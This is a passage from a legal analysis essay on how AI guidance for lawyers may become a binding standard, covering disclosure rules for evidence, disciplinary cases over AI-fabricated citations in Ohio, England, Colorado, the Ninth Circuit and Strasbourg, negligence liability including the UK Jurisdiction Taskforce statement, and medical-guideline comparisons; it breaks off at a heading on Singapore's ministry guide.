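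Supporters can reply that the rule should depend on what the AI did, not which software it came in. Spelling correction and transcription would be exempt, while drafting an argument would count. Canada's notice works roughly like this, and it is far better than an order covering "any AI". This approach still leaves hard cases, such as a paragraph that a lawyer wrote, a chatbot rewrote and the lawyer revised. Nearly every brief would also carry the label once nearly all lawyers draft with AI.

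A certificate that someone has read the cited cases avoids the problem, because it is equally useful however many lawyers use AI. It does not need to mention AI. A certificate that a named person had opened every cited authority would also guard against a paralegal's careless errors, and would restate what *Noland* already requires in California.

The case for declaring AI use is much stronger for evidence. A judge can check a citation regardless of who or what wrote it, but has no similar way to check a witness's memory. If a chatbot has supplied a detail or turned a doubtful recollection into a confident one, the written statement won't show it. In a rape trial in Lewes, documents on the phone of the prosecution's only witness revealed that the witness had used AI to rehearse for cross-examination. The trial judge stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, partly because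 the documents could go before the jury, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). The other side can address AI's influence in cross-examination if it knows the witness used AI.

Influence is hard to define. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that routine preparation and research could fall within the Civil Justice Council's wording. Suppose a witness asks a chatbot to arrange her old emails by date, reads the result, and remembers a meeting she had forgotten. She writes every word of her statement herself, but it would not mention the meeting if she had not used the chatbot, and she has to decide whether she can truthfully sign.

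## Disciplinary decisions

A judge can fine a lawyer over a fabricated citation, but a separate disciplinary body usually decides whether that lawyer may keep practising. Its decisions are a good place to look for signs that guidance has hardened into a binding standard, because a prosecutor has to name the provisions the lawyer is accused of breaking. If guidance now works as a rule, it should appear in the charges or in the reasons for the penalty.

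### From referral to penalty

The case of Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, reached Ohio's highest court about a year and a half after she filed a brief citing four cases that do not exist. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she filed it in 2025 while representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city. The federal court told her to produce the cases or explain why she could not, and she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. At a hearing in October, she offered three cases with different dates, courts or names, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. In *Safe Choice v. City of Cleveland* (2025), issued two days later, the court decided against contempt but ordered her to show why she had not violated Rule 11. It then fined her $7,500 and made her send its order to the Cleveland bar association.

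That association represents lawyers and also brings disciplinary cases. Its complaint to the Ohio Supreme Court's Board of Professional Conduct covered five client matters, including the Cleveland brief. The board held a hearing in March 2026 and recommended suspension, and on 24 November the Supreme Court suspended Wilson indefinitely. Under Ohio's rules, she must wait at least two years before asking to return. On the AI brief, the board found that she had asserted a point with no support in law and had knowingly disobeyed a court. The penalty is poor evidence of how Ohio would punish a lawyer for fake citations alone, because another client had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her and she had paid none of the court-ordered sums by the time of the hearing.

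In England the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) investigates a referral and decides whether to prosecute. The independent Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal then certifies whether there is a case to answer, hears it and chooses the penalty. Judges now refer lawyers readily. The Law Gazette reports that Fiona Lindsley, an Upper Tribunal judge, sent two immigration solicitors to the SRA over false citations and held that it was no excuse if junior staff had done the work. False citations had become so common that the judicial review claim form now requires lawyers to sign a statement that the authorities they cite exist. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools* adds that solicitors can expect a referral if they fail to warn the people they supervise about using non-specialist AI for legal research.

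The *Ayinde* referrals have moved slowly. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal heard its first contested case about AI on 29 July 2026, nearly fourteen months after Sharp's judgment, but the defendant was neither Abid Hussain nor Victor Amadigwe, the two solicitors her court had referred. Sarah Forey, a barrister, answers to the Bar Standards Board and a different tribunal. Sharp had asked the regulators for more than guidance, but the SRA's publications in the meantime included a set of compliance tips on AI.

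### Lawyers who lied afterwards

Colorado suspended Zachariah Crabill in November 2023, five months after the *Mata* sanctions. Crabill had never drafted a motion to set aside a judgment, so he took cases from ChatGPT and filed the motion without reading them. He discovered before the hearing that they were wrong or fictitious, but did not withdraw the motion or tell the court. When the judge raised doubts, he blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit admitting what he had done. In *People v. Crabill* the state's presiding disciplinary judge approved an agreed suspension of a year and a day, of which Crabill had to serve 90 days if he completed two years' probation. He had broken the conduct rules on competence, diligence, knowingly false statements to a court, and dishonesty. He filed the motion in May 2023, when there was almost no AI guidance to cite.

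*‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) reports that an Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months for misleading the court about using ChatGPT, and that the lawyer had no disciplinary record in a 30-year career.

*Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gives the fullest account of how judges weigh lying about a mistake against the mistake itself. Mike Sethi signed the briefs and William Rounds argued the case, an asylum appeal that their clients won. Their firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments, and neither lawyer normally checked the citations. The opening brief cited two invented cases and included two quotations that were not in the opinions cited. Sethi filed a motion calling the invented cases typographical errors and offering real ones with similar names, but those did not support the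 brief's points either. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

The judges found that Sethi had breached an appellate rule requiring citations to authority, along with California's conduct rules on competence, diligence and meritorious claims. They considered it irrelevant to these breaches whether AI had produced the errors. AI use mattered to the remaining charge, candour, because both men had denied or hidden it. The court inferred that the men knew the errors were not typing mistakes, because mistyping could not turn "Udo v. Garland, 32 F.4th 1198" into "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742".

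The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether they used AI and which tool. The judges wrote that an early admission and apology might have earned a lighter sanction, and that the gravity of the discipline "is owed to this repeated failure of candor". They also wrote that a lawyer who finds a hallucination in a filing must tell the court and the opponent immediately, describe the error and disclose how it happened. It is not enough to replace the fake case with a real one and call the first an error.

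### How one forum copies another's suspension

The Ninth Circuit's order applied only to appeals in that court, but Sethi's firm mostly handles immigration cases, which begin elsewhere. Twelve days after the order, government disciplinary counsel asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend him too. The Board is part of the US Justice Department and hears appeals from the immigration courts. Its regulations required it to suspend Sethi immediately once it had a certified copy of a federal court's suspension, and *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026) barred him from practicing in the rest of the immigration system.

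This is reciprocal discipline, in which one forum adopts another's penalty without trying the facts again. The regulations create a presumption that the second penalty follows the first. A lawyer can rebut it by showing that the first proceeding denied due process, that the proof of misconduct was seriously deficient, or that copying the penalty would be a grave injustice. Sethi disputed that he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit, argued that a disclosure requirement would protect the public well enough, and warned of the effect on his clients. The Board found these arguments insufficient and suspended him for six months from practice before the immigration courts, the Board and the Department of Homeland Security. It backdated the suspension to 13 June, when the Ninth Circuit's began, and designated the decision as precedent on 1 October.

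Wilson's case was different because the Ohio board held its own hearing and considered four other matters. Copying another forum's suspension is faster than holding a new hearing, and it prevents a suspended lawyer from continuing to practise in another jurisdiction. It also requires lawyers to raise any defence in the first forum. If a court based a suspension on a questionable reading of a bar association's advice, the next forum would probably adopt the suspension without checking whether the reading was right.

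### Severe penalties with no lie alleged

Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered with the SRA, lost his registration over AI errors that the regulator never called dishonest (*Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar*, Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, 2026). He was defending himself against a charge based on his criminal conviction for knowingly employing a client who had no right to work in Britain. His written answer, filed in March 2026, gave wrong citations for two real cases and cited two others for points they do not support. The SRA wrote to him about the errors and directed him to *Ayinde*. The next day he admitted using AI, apologised and sent corrections, but he had also drafted these with AI and they contained new errors.

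The SRA added charges under its Principles on the administration of justice, public trust and integrity, and under two paragraphs of its Code, on misleading a court and on making only properly arguable submissions. The tribunal rejected Kumar's argument that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. It gave "very substantial weight" to the fact that he had repeated the conduct after a warning. It struck him off and said it would have done so for either the conviction or the AI errors alone.

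That is the harshest penalty in any of these decisions for some of the mildest errors, since every case named in the findings is real. The man had a recent conviction and, the tribunal found, had misled his regulator about it. The tribunal said the conviction made no difference, but that is hard to test until someone with a clean record does the same thing. It also said that it was not trying to bind other panels, and that citing cases that don't exist might in some circumstances be worse than citing real ones wrongly.

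The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg also imposed a long exclusion without accusing the lawyer of lying. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted using AI and accepted that she had not checked the result adequately. She described the problems as inaccuracies and citation errors. The court found repeated, substantive errors, many of which a "cursory check" of its case-law database would have revealed, and said that it had spent considerable time verifying her submission. Rule 44D lets the court exclude representatives only in "exceptional circumstances". The court held that her conduct qualified and barred her for two years, though only from that court.

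Lying therefore explains the North American suspensions better than the European ones. Even in the United States the penalty for lying varies. In *Fletcher* the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500 for her evasions, the same sum as in *Lnu*, and did not suspend her. Sethi had cited invented cases in at least two other appeals, which probably counted against him. Kumar's repetition resembles a lie in that he had clear notice of the problem and made it worse. The Strasbourg ban rests on the scale of the carelessness and the work it caused. A first offence can still end without a suspension, as when a Massachusetts lawyer who filed fictitious citations received a public reprimand on top of a $2,000 fine.

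### Is anyone disciplined for departing from guidance?

Every finding in these decisions rests on a conduct rule, a court rule or a court order, as it must, so nobody was disciplined for breaching guidance alone. It is harder to tell whether guidance supplied the meaning of the rule, and the answer differs from case to case when the guidance is removed from the reasoning.

In *Kumar* the tribunal considered three SRA publications on AI: the November 2023 *Risk Outlook* report, a June 2025 paper on technology, and the February 2026 compliance tips. It took no specific requirement from them. It found the breaches on Kumar's own admissions and took the duty to check research from *Ayinde*. But the publications weakened one of his excuses, that he had been out of practice and unaware of the warnings. The tribunal treated this as blaming others and as a lack of insight. Without the publications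 he would have had a slightly better excuse for the first document, but still none for the second, because the SRA had sent him the leading case by then.

*Lnu* comes closer to turning guidance into a binding standard. The judges quoted the California State Bar's practical guidance on AI to show that competence requires more than removing false results. The guidance made no difference there, because *Noland* imposes the same duty to read every case. But the court also relied on an advisory committee's note to one of its own rules, under which a signature attests that the signer "has reviewed the filing" and is responsible for its accuracy. The appellate rule itself requires only a signature, but the judges concluded from the note that whoever signs must have read the cited authorities. The note is dated 1 December 2025, after Sethi had filed his briefs and Rounds had argued the case. Sethi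 would have lost on competence without the note, but the court's conclusion about what an appellate signature attests relies heavily on it.

English tribunals are unlikely to turn detailed advice into rules because the threshold for misconduct is high. The Court of Appeal held in *Dentons v SRA* (2026) that a breach must be serious, and the tribunal in *Kumar* asked whether competent and reputable solicitors would regard the conduct as professional misconduct. A solicitor who ignored one of the SRA's compliance tips and did no damage would hardly meet that test. Guidance may matter more below the threshold, where a regulator can settle a complaint with a warning and the solicitor has little reason to contest its reading of the rules. Regulators publish few reasons for these outcomes.

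### Regulators that advise and prosecute

The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which investigates and prosecutes the state's lawyers, published *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* in October 2025. *Paste in Haste*, an article by Andreoni, the commission's senior counsel for ethics education, describes the guide's method. Lawyers sort their information into four levels of sensitivity and their AI tools into four levels of security, from public to enterprise, and a matrix shows which information may go into which tool. The article also lists practices meant to make AI-assisted citations "professionally defensible", such as looking up and reading every case and keeping a log of where and how the lawyer verified it.

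Part of this advice is stricter than the conduct rules. Under the guide, confidential data should never go into a public AI tool, even if the client consents, whereas the Illinois confidentiality rule lets a lawyer reveal a client's information with informed consent. If a lawyer explains the risks of a free chatbot, gets the client's written agreement, and pastes in the client's lease, she departs from the guide without breaching the rule's text. The ARDC could still charge her with incompetence, arguing that no careful lawyer would offer a client that choice. If that charge succeeded, the guide would in effect have become an enforceable standard even where it is stricter than the confidentiality rule. None of the decisions here involves such a charge, and no one has been penalized for lacking a log either.

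A prosecutor has good reasons to publish advice. It sees what goes wrong, and lawyers learn in advance how it reads the rules. But it may then cite its own reading as authority, as the SRA's counsel did in *Kumar* by quoting an SRA topic guide on when misleading a court breaches Principle 1. The tribunal is a safeguard against this because it is separate from the prosecutor and can disagree.

Ohio's arrangement provides less protection at the hearing. Benesch's *Ohio Board of Professional Conduct Issues Ohio Ethics Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the board that hears disciplinary cases has written its own AI guide and now counts AI as a "relevant technology" that lawyers must keep up with. A lawyer who thinks the guide misreads a rule would have to argue this before the board that wrote it, though the Supreme Court makes the final decision. The guide came out after Wilson's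 hearing, so it could not have warned her.

### Would following the guide be a defence?

The question hardly arises for invented cases, because a lawyer who had read every cited case would have noticed that one did not exist. It does arise with smaller errors. Suppose an Illinois lawyer reads forty cases, logs each one, and then lets an AI tool tidy the brief's formatting an hour before the deadline. The tool alters a quotation, and she files the brief without noticing.

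A charge of knowingly misleading the court would fail, because she did not know. The log would not disprove carelessness in the last hour, but it is good evidence that she is a competent lawyer who made a mistake, which matters to the competence charge and to the penalty. The ARDC would also look unfair if it prosecuted someone who had done everything its own publications recommend. A court applying its filing rules may be less sympathetic. The Ninth Circuit held that a firm's policy against AI was irrelevant to whether its lawyers had answered honestly, and that a lawyer's responsibility for a signed filing does not depend on the tools used to draft it. It accepted, however, that minor typographical errors are not violations, and the English tribunal wrote that not every mistake deserves a regulator's attention.

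The guide would help more with confidentiality. Illinois lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information, and a lawyer who used a class of tool approved for her data has an obvious argument that her efforts were reasonable, even if the vendor later leaks the data. The argument would not make her immune, because the ARDC's guide does not bind the Illinois Supreme Court, which has the final say on discipline. A federal judge in Chicago is even freer to expect more than the guide does. If that judge suspended her, she would need to raise the guide in that proceeding, because another court or disciplinary body that imposes the same suspension may refuse to hear the argument later.

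## Negligence claims

Fining or suspending a lawyer does not compensate the client whose case the lawyer damaged. The client has to sue, usually in negligence. "Standard of care" has its strict meaning only in negligence claims, so a negligence judgment would be the best evidence that AI guidance has become a standard of care. No court in England or the United States appears to have decided a claim against a professional by relying on AI guidance. Predicting how guidance would affect such a claim therefore requires reasoning from older law, which is fairly clear.

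### How guidance would enter a claim

Suppose a solicitor has to review 300 contracts of a business that her client is buying. She has an AI tool summarise them, checks ten summaries against the originals, finds no mistakes and relies on the other 290. One of those omits a clause that lets the business's largest customer leave if the owner changes. The customer leaves, and the client sues her for the money it overpaid.

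Claims over subtle AI errors are probably a bigger threat to lawyers than claims over invented cases. Cécile Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer writing in the Law Gazette, expects future claims to involve a clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position, or a summary that omits a qualification that the conclusion depends on. An opponent often finds a fake case within weeks, but nobody may notice a bad summary until the client has lost money.

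The company's lawyers must first plead the duty, the conduct that breached it and the loss. They can't sue for breach of guidance, because guidance gives nobody a right to damages. They would plead that the solicitor did not check enough of the summaries, and cite published warnings as support. She could reply that careful firms work the same way. If she practised in America, she could also cite the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, which accepts testing on a sample for some contract reviews. Some American states, including New Jersey and Georgia, require the client to file an affidavit from a suitably qualified expert at or near the start of the case. The expert may well consult the guidance before signing, so the guidance can influence which claims go ahead.

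In an American trial, the client usually can't hand the guidance to the jury, because it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as true. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(18) lets an expert read passages aloud from a publication that the court accepts as a reliable authority, but the jury does not get the publication as an exhibit. Clients generally need an expert anyway, unless the failing is so plain that a jury can recognise it unaided. Citing a case that doesn't exist might well be that plain. If so, the client would have little need of the guidance, though all of it agrees on this point.

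English judges decide professional negligence claims without a jury, usually after hearing experts from the profession concerned. They rely less on experts in claims against solicitors, because they consider themselves able to assess legal work. In *Midland Bank Trust Co v Hett, Stubbs & Kemp* (1979), Mr Justice Oliver gave little weight to solicitors' evidence of what they would have done themselves, but said that courts should hear evidence of a standard "laid down by a professional institute or sanctioned by common usage". A Law Society or Bar Council document could qualify as a standard laid down by a professional institute, although the solicitor would object that a document which says it is not binding does not lay down a standard. If the judge rejected that objection, the judge would consider the guidance without any expert to explain that good firms do something else, so it could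 count for more against a lawyer than similar guidance would against a doctor.

Finally, the judge or jury has to weigh the guidance against proof of what competent lawyers actually do. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* predicts that this proof will be crucial and that guidance will help to inform it. In England, under *Bolam*, if some responsible firms check ten summaries in 300, stricter guidance does not make the practice negligent. The company would have to argue under *Bolitho* that the practice is illogical.

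If a solicitor checks ten of 300 AI contract summaries, and the tool makes a serious omission in one contract in twenty, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be right, and the other 290 will contain about 14 or 15 serious omissions. This calculation would probably hurt the solicitor's case more than any bar association's advice. An American jury would more likely hear two experts disagree about what a reasonably competent lawyer does, and would use the guidance to help decide which to believe.

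Vandercruyssen and Drawbell argue in *The evolving standard* that a solicitor's failure to meet applicable guidance may suggest a breach, but that compliance does not automatically defeat a claim, because a court can still apply *Bolitho* to it.

### The claims so far

EPIC, an American insurance broker, surveyed senior claims executives at 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, the largest American law firms by revenue. Seven of the 13 reported an increase in AI-related malpractice claims over the past year. Insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but had not seen claims, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026).

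The survey counted insurers rather than claims, so seven insurers with one new claim each would produce the same result. "AI-related" could also cover many kinds of claim, and EPIC sells insurance to law firms, which gives it a reason to draw attention to new risks. Bolivar reports in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* that conflicts of interest remain the leading cause of malpractice claims, with 46% of insurers ranking them first or second.

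Guidance may already matter at this stage without leaving any public trace. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, told Snape that many underwriters ask firms additional questions about AI. Bar association documents are an obvious source for those questions. If a claim follows, the insurer's lawyers will compare what the firm did with the same documents when they advise whether to settle. A settlement reached for that reason would be an example of guidance hardening into a standard without a court judgment.

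The public cases that look most relevant are not claims by clients over their advisers' use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) describes a malpractice suit that Reaves Law Firm brought against its lawyers, Baker Donelson, after losing an employment case with a judgment of more than $3.6 million against it. The AI errors were in Reaves's own filings in the malpractice suit, which contained invented quotations, and the judge ordered Reaves to compensate Baker Donelson. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), which Perrault discusses, AI-assisted material came before the English High Court without adequate checking. The firm apologised and reported itself to its regulator, but the case was not a client's negligence claim.

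In a third case, the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* recounts that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon and a year later asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was "gaslighting" her. She then dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help. A court refused, and she sued Nippon again. Nippon's suit against OpenAI is unlikely to settle what a lawyer owes a client, because no lawyer's conduct is in question.

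The many sanctions orders over fabricated citations have led to few negligence judgments because judges usually try to make the lawyer pay for the fabrication, as Mohan did in Singapore, and each success leaves the client with less to sue for. The case of Arleesha Wilson, a suspended Cleveland lawyer, illustrates this. A couple who owned a commercial building had a large loss and won $625,000 from her. Court News Ohio reports that they were suing a roofing company and that Wilson's inaction prolonged the dispute. Another client, a security company, may have lost almost nothing from a brief that contained invented cases. The federal court fined Wilson over them and sent the lawsuit back to state court, where the company could presumably continue it.

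### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

With few decisions available, lawyers in England have turned to a prediction, the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published it in July 2026. A group of barristers led by Matthew Lavy KC wrote it after a public consultation. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce and heads the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, wrote in the foreword that this was "an area where few cases have yet reached the courts".

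The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on liability for AI harms concludes that existing law can resolve most disputes over AI and that England needs no new liability regime. Professionals must use reasonable care and skill with AI as with anything else, and what that requires is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted in Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). At paragraph 62 the Taskforce explains that a court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done and that any applicable regulatory guidelines form part of the assessment, so it treats guidance as evidence rather than as the test.

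It then describes conduct that would probably be negligent. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes several of its examples. Any professional who leaves an AI system's output unsupervised "is likely to be found negligent". Putting a client's confidential information into an insecure system is "highly likely to be a breach of duty". Professionals should investigate a system before using it for clients, particularly if it is new or comes from an untested supplier, and should make sure somebody has tested it enough for the task. They must also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how it works.

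The Law Gazette reports that Lavy insists the drafters described the law as it is and deliberately gave no opinion on what it should be. That is easy to accept for oversight and confidentiality, where the examples apply old duties to a new tool. The requirement to explain how the tool works is harder to find in existing law. Solicitors have never had to tell clients how a legal database ranks its search results, and a client may reasonably care much more about who checks the work. If a judge held a solicitor negligent for being unable to give that explanation, the ruling would be hard to reach without the statement, and the statement itself would have become part of the standard of care.

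English judges have adopted the Taskforce's work before. In November 2019 it published a statement that cryptoassets could be property. Within a month, in *AA v Persons Unknown*, a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin, Mr Justice Bryan adopted its analysis, while acknowledging that it was not a statement of the law. He had few other authorities to rely on, and so will any judge who hears an early negligence claim about AI.

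The Taskforce now calls its AI statement "authoritative" in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. In *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya accepts that the statement is not binding but has no doubt that it will be persuasive. The firm also expects AI guidance from professional bodies, such as the chartered surveyors' body, to shape how courts assess liability. A judge who follows the statement will look to professional guidance, and professional bodies that revise their guidance will probably quote the statement. Both will then look better supported than they are, as the Bar Council's document and *Ayinde* already do.

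### Liability for not using AI

The Taskforce also considers that a professional can be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the Taskforce's three examples. The first is a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely good at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. The second is an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud when there are too many transactions for people to review. The third is a solicitor who does not advise a client facing a large document review that it "may wish to consider some form of AI-assisted tool".

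The solicitor's duty is lighter than that of the radiologist and the auditor, who had to use the tool. The solicitor only had to mention it, because the client pays for the review and may prefer to accept the risk of a manual one. This example also has the most support in existing practice. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point to *Gormsen v Meta*, in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal left the supervising solicitor to decide how to search for documents and accepted that better technology can change what counts as a reasonable and proportionate search.

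A profession that mostly avoids a useful tool can't rely entirely on common practice to show that it took reasonable care. The classic authority is an American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had received radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. In 1932, the federal appeals court in New York found both tugs unseaworthy, even though only one company regularly supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts make the final decision.

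Hand may not have needed that principle, because the trial judge had found that tugs on that coast almost universally carried radios. American courts have also deferred more to professions than to businesses such as tug operators, and traditionally let doctors' customary practice define the standard of care. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court found eye specialists negligent for not giving a young patient an inexpensive, harmless pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people of that age. In England, *Bolitho* has much the same effect as Hand's opinion, and the Taskforce relies on *Bolitho*'s logic for the radiologist.

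In both American cases the precaution was cheap and reliable and would probably have prevented the harm. An automated citation checker nearly meets those conditions today, and Judge Miller's remarks about Westlaw's checker in *Nuvola* follow similar reasoning. AI that drafts legal arguments is much further from doing so, because its errors can cost the client as much as its speed saves.

Most guidance warns lawyers about AI, so a lawyer who avoided the technology can cite years of official caution in her defence. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos described a school of thought that lawyers may use AI only in the most regulated circumstances, and a court would find it hard to call everyone in that school irresponsible. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, writing about the Taskforce's draft, thought that non-use would not often be negligent at present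 and gave good reasons for it, such as confidentiality, cost and unreliability. They added that professionals should consider these reasons at the time, not invent them later. Their estimate may soon be out of date. Snape cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI for work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Majority use does not prove that competent lawyers must use a tool, but it makes refusal look more like a choice that needs a reason.

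A client who sues a professional for not using AI must also prove what the AI would have found. Clyde & Co expects this to be difficult if nobody can reproduce the output that proper use would have generated. A patient's lawyers could run the old scan through the tumour-detection system, but by then the hospital might have only a later, better version, whose results would prove little about the version it could have bought. Document review is easier to reconstruct because the documents still exist and the client only needs to show that the tool would have found one that mattered.

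### What the client has lost

A client who proves breach must still prove loss, and the rules on loss can matter more than any bar association's guidance. Suppose a client has a claim worth 300,000 with a 40% chance of success. The client's lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a crucial filing, does not check it, and cites invented cases. The judge strikes out the filing, and the claim fails as a result.

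In England the client must show that he would probably have pursued the claim and that it had a real chance of succeeding. The court then values the chance, so the client recovers 120,000 for losing a 40% chance of winning 300,000. An American court generally holds a trial within a trial to decide whether the client would probably have won the original case. A 40% chance falls short of that, so he recovers nothing. With a 60% chance, he would recover 180,000 in England and the full 300,000 in America.

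Guidance does not affect any of these figures. Even if warnings from a dozen bar associations proved that the lawyer should have checked her citations, the American client would still get nothing. American lawyers are therefore least exposed to negligence claims when their cases are weak, which is presumably also when a chatbot's invented authority is most tempting.

The rules are nearly the opposite for doctors. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords awarded no damages to a patient whose chance of surviving ten years had fallen from 42% to 25% after a doctor's negligence, because he would probably not have survived that long even with proper care. Many American states do compensate patients for such a lost chance. English courts justify treating doctors differently on the ground that the course of a disease is a fact the claimant must prove, whereas what a judge or another person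 would have decided can be valued as a chance.

The Taskforce discusses two other doctrines that could change the outcome. One is material contribution. When several breaches of duty combine to cause one harm, and none was necessary or sufficient alone, English law sometimes lets a claimant succeed by showing that a breach materially contributed to the harm. The Taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why that could not apply to AI. If a judge struck out the filing because of both one firm's fake cases and another firm's missed deadlines, the doctrine might help the client hold either firm responsible for the strike-out, but it would not improve his 40% chance.

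Contributory negligence reduces damages when claimants are partly to blame for their own loss. A solicitor who submits a client's AI research without checking it, as Abid Hussain did in the Qatar National Bank case, could argue that the client supplied the false cases. A judge might reduce the damages, but probably only a little, since checking the law is most of what a client pays a solicitor to do.

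Damages are also limited to losses within the scope of the duty the professional took on. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell cite *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021) for this rule. The solicitor in the earlier example may be liable for the loss of the customer who left, but not for any further fall in the business's value caused by a recession.

### Clinical guidelines

Courts have far more experience with advisory documents in medicine. NICE, which advises the health service in England, publishes treatment guidelines and tells doctors that they are not mandatory. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a patient argued that his surgeon had operated on his knee contrary to a NICE guideline. Mr Justice Birss held that a doctor who departs from a guideline will probably have to explain why, and that how good the explanation must be depends partly on the strength of the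 guideline. The surgeon had an explanation, and the claim failed.

Guidelines can also weaken an expert's evidence. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes a claim against University College Hospital over an abnormal hip on an X-ray ordered for a different reason. One expert testified that he was not really concerned about missing such a subtle abnormality. CMS notes that this conflicted with both published professional guidance and the evidence of the radiologists who had originally read the images. The court rejected his view of how severe an abnormality must be before a radiologist should be expected to identify it. The radiologists' evidence would probably have been enough without the guidance. In these cases, guidelines usually support one side's experts and rarely decide the outcome alone.

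American evidence suggests that guidelines hurt defendants more often than they help them. *Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams et al., 1995) reviewed 259 claims at two malpractice insurers. Guidelines played a part in only 17, against the doctor in 12 and in the doctor's favour in 4. The sample is small and old, but the imbalance makes sense, because a patient whose doctor followed the guidelines has less reason to sue and less chance of finding a lawyer to take the case. In the 1990s Maine tried to make guidelines more protective by letting doctors use compliance with certain guidelines as a defence and barring patients from using the same guidelines as evidence of negligence, but doctors hardly ever used the defence.

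If AI guidance follows this pattern, a lawyer who departs from it will have to explain why, and clients will cite it more often than lawyers do. The comparison is weaker in other respects. NICE bases its recommendations on systematic reviews of trials, so a doctor who ignores one is usually ignoring evidence about patient outcomes. Bar associations reason mostly from conduct rules, so a court has less reason to defer to their view of how many contract summaries a careful lawyer would check. A clinical guideline may also specify which patients should have an operation, whereas much AI guidance only calls for an appropriate amount of checking, a standard that both sides in a lawsuit can claim to have applied.

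Hospitals also differ from law firms. The Taskforce considers that an English hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so the hospital is likely to be liable when its AI harms them, even if it was careful in allowing the AI's use. Following a guideline perfectly would therefore do little to protect the hospital, though it could still protect an individual doctor.

Guidelines protect doctors mainly because good treatment often fails. Lawyers rarely need that protection over citations, since a lawyer who has read every case she cites will not cite one that doesn't exist. The solicitor with 300 contracts is much more like a doctor, because she could follow the best available advice on sampling and still miss the clause about the largest customer. The guidance would then be as useful to her as to the company suing her.

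## Who writes the guidance and who answers for it

If a committee's advice can help decide who pays damages or loses a licence, it matters how the committee came to write it. Four questions test whether a text of this kind is accountable:

- Who drafted it, and does the public know their names?
- Who could comment before it was final?
- Who can overturn it, other than the people who wrote it?
- Did the people it binds have notice, meaning a fair chance to learn the standard before they acted?

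### An ABA committee opinion

The ABA's Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility wrote Formal Opinion 512. The association's president appoints the committee's members, who are practising lawyers, academics and judges, and the opinion lists their names. The committee usually publishes its opinions without asking the public to comment on a draft. The House of Delegates, which sets ABA policy, votes on the Model Rules but not on the committee's interpretations of them. A state court can ignore the opinion. But a lawyer who thinks the opinion is wrong, for example in letting lawyers check a tool's output less as they gain experience with it, has nobody to appeal to, and in practice only the committee will replace the opinion.

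Some state bars involve more people in producing their guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names everyone on the drafting committee, including the student interns, and the association's House of Delegates approved the text on 31 October. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Florida lawyers can object to the proposal before it becomes the Bar's advice. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants a national framework on AI in the Model Rules. The ABA's delegates would have to vote on that change.

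### Singapore's ministry guide

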